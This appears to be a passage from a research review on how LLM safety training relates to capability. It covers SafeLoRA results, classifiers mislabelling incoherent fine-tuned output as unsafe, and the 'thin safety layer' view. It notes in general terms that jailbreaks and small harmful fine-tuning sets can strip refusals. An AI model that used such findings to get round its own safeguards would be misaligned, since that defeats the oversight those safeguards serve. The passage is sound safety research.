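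There is better evidence for entanglement than the loss of safety itself. Ponkshe and colleagues used random directions as a control and found that the directions most changed by safety training also helped models learn other things. Accuracy also collapsed when Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal, which suggests that safety and capability overlap. It is reasonable to expect some overlap, because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse selectively.

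Protecting safety does not always reduce capability, however, which suggests that the two are not completely entangled. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary adapters with SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a task adapter towards directions taken from the difference between a base model and its aligned version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate ordinary adapter scored 74.1% on science questions and the most accurate SafeLoRA adapter scored 69.9%. On Qwen-3-4B, SafeLoRA raised the mathematics score from 72.8% to 79.1% and lowered the share of harmful responses from 8.5% to 6.9%. The effect of protecting safety on capability therefore depends on the model and the task. One method's effect on capability is also an imperfect guide to how the network is organised, because the method may protect the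 wrong directions.

### When lost capability looks like lost safety

Both arguments assume that the measurements separate safety from capability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran their study mainly to check this. They used adapters to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models on harmless data, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The safety training was in the models' own weights.

ARC is a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Training on it raised the accuracy of Qwen-3-4B from 78.2% to 86.9%, but also raised the share of responses that Llama Guard marked harmful from 27.0% to 48.7%. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read responses from models trained on such data, they found many single letters or other fragments, which Llama Guard often marked unsafe even though they could help nobody cause harm. The models had partly lost the ability to write a coherent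 answer, and the classifier recorded this as a loss of safety, so the result is not a clean single dissociation in which capability improves and safety worsens. Huang and colleagues had earlier found the opposite error, in which one-word replies made a model look safer.

Measured safety also depends on the test questions. Fine-tuning on mathematics made Llama-3.1-8B look safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. Counting refusals also gave different results from counting harmful answers, because a model can give a harmless reply without refusing. When Lee and colleagues froze part of each network, the share of replies that neither refused nor contained anything unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these replies commented that the request was illegal or unethical, a sign of remaining caution that a refusal count alone would have missed.

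Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's answers beside its safety scores, since high perplexity can reveal incoherent text. This check misses a model stuck repeating one phrase, because such predictable text has low perplexity. Azizi and colleagues instead discarded answers with too much repetition before scoring safety. Using both checks and reading a sample of answers would catch more of the ways a broken model can be mistaken for an unsafe one.

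### Safety as a thin layer

Some researchers describe safety as a thin layer over capability. On this view, pretraining gives the model the knowledge and skill to answer harmful requests, and safety training makes a small change that leads it to refuse them. The model keeps the knowledge, so anyone who gets around the refusal can still use it.

A good deal of evidence fits the view that safety is separate from capability. Jailbreaks can obtain harmful answers without changing any weights, so the model must still be able to give them. Fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can remove refusal, and that is probably too little data to teach a model chemistry or programming. Base models already distinguish many harmful prompts from harmless ones, so safety training may only have to connect that distinction to a refusal. Lee and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that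 safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. If those tokens begin a helpful answer, the model often continues it.

A thin safety layer relies on the model's general capability to understand requests, so it is not a separate safety system, even though the capability can work without it. The view therefore predicts a single dissociation, in which a model can lose refusal and keep its general ability but cannot go on refusing selectively once it no longer understands language. The results for Qwen3-1.7B with half its transformer layers are consistent with this prediction. A reliable double dissociation, in which a model lost most of its general ability but still separated harmful from harmless requests, would count against the view.

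Orgad and colleagues' findings also challenge the view. They found that the weights needed for harmful answers were easier to separate from general ability in aligned models than in their pretrained versions. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the separation grew gradually, especially after preference training. If alignment training caused this, it reorganised how the model produces harmful answers as well as teaching the model to refuse to give them. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that more training of any kind might have contributed, and that only a controlled experiment could distinguish this from an effect of alignment training.

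Orgad and colleagues studied models whose developers had already finished aligning them, so it remains unknown whether a low-rank update can make the weights needed only for harmful answers easier to separate from the rest. To test this, researchers could train one adapter on refusals and another on unrelated data, merge each into its own copy of the same base model, and search both copies for those weights. If the weights became easier to separate only in the copy with the safety adapter, refusal training itself would be the likely cause.
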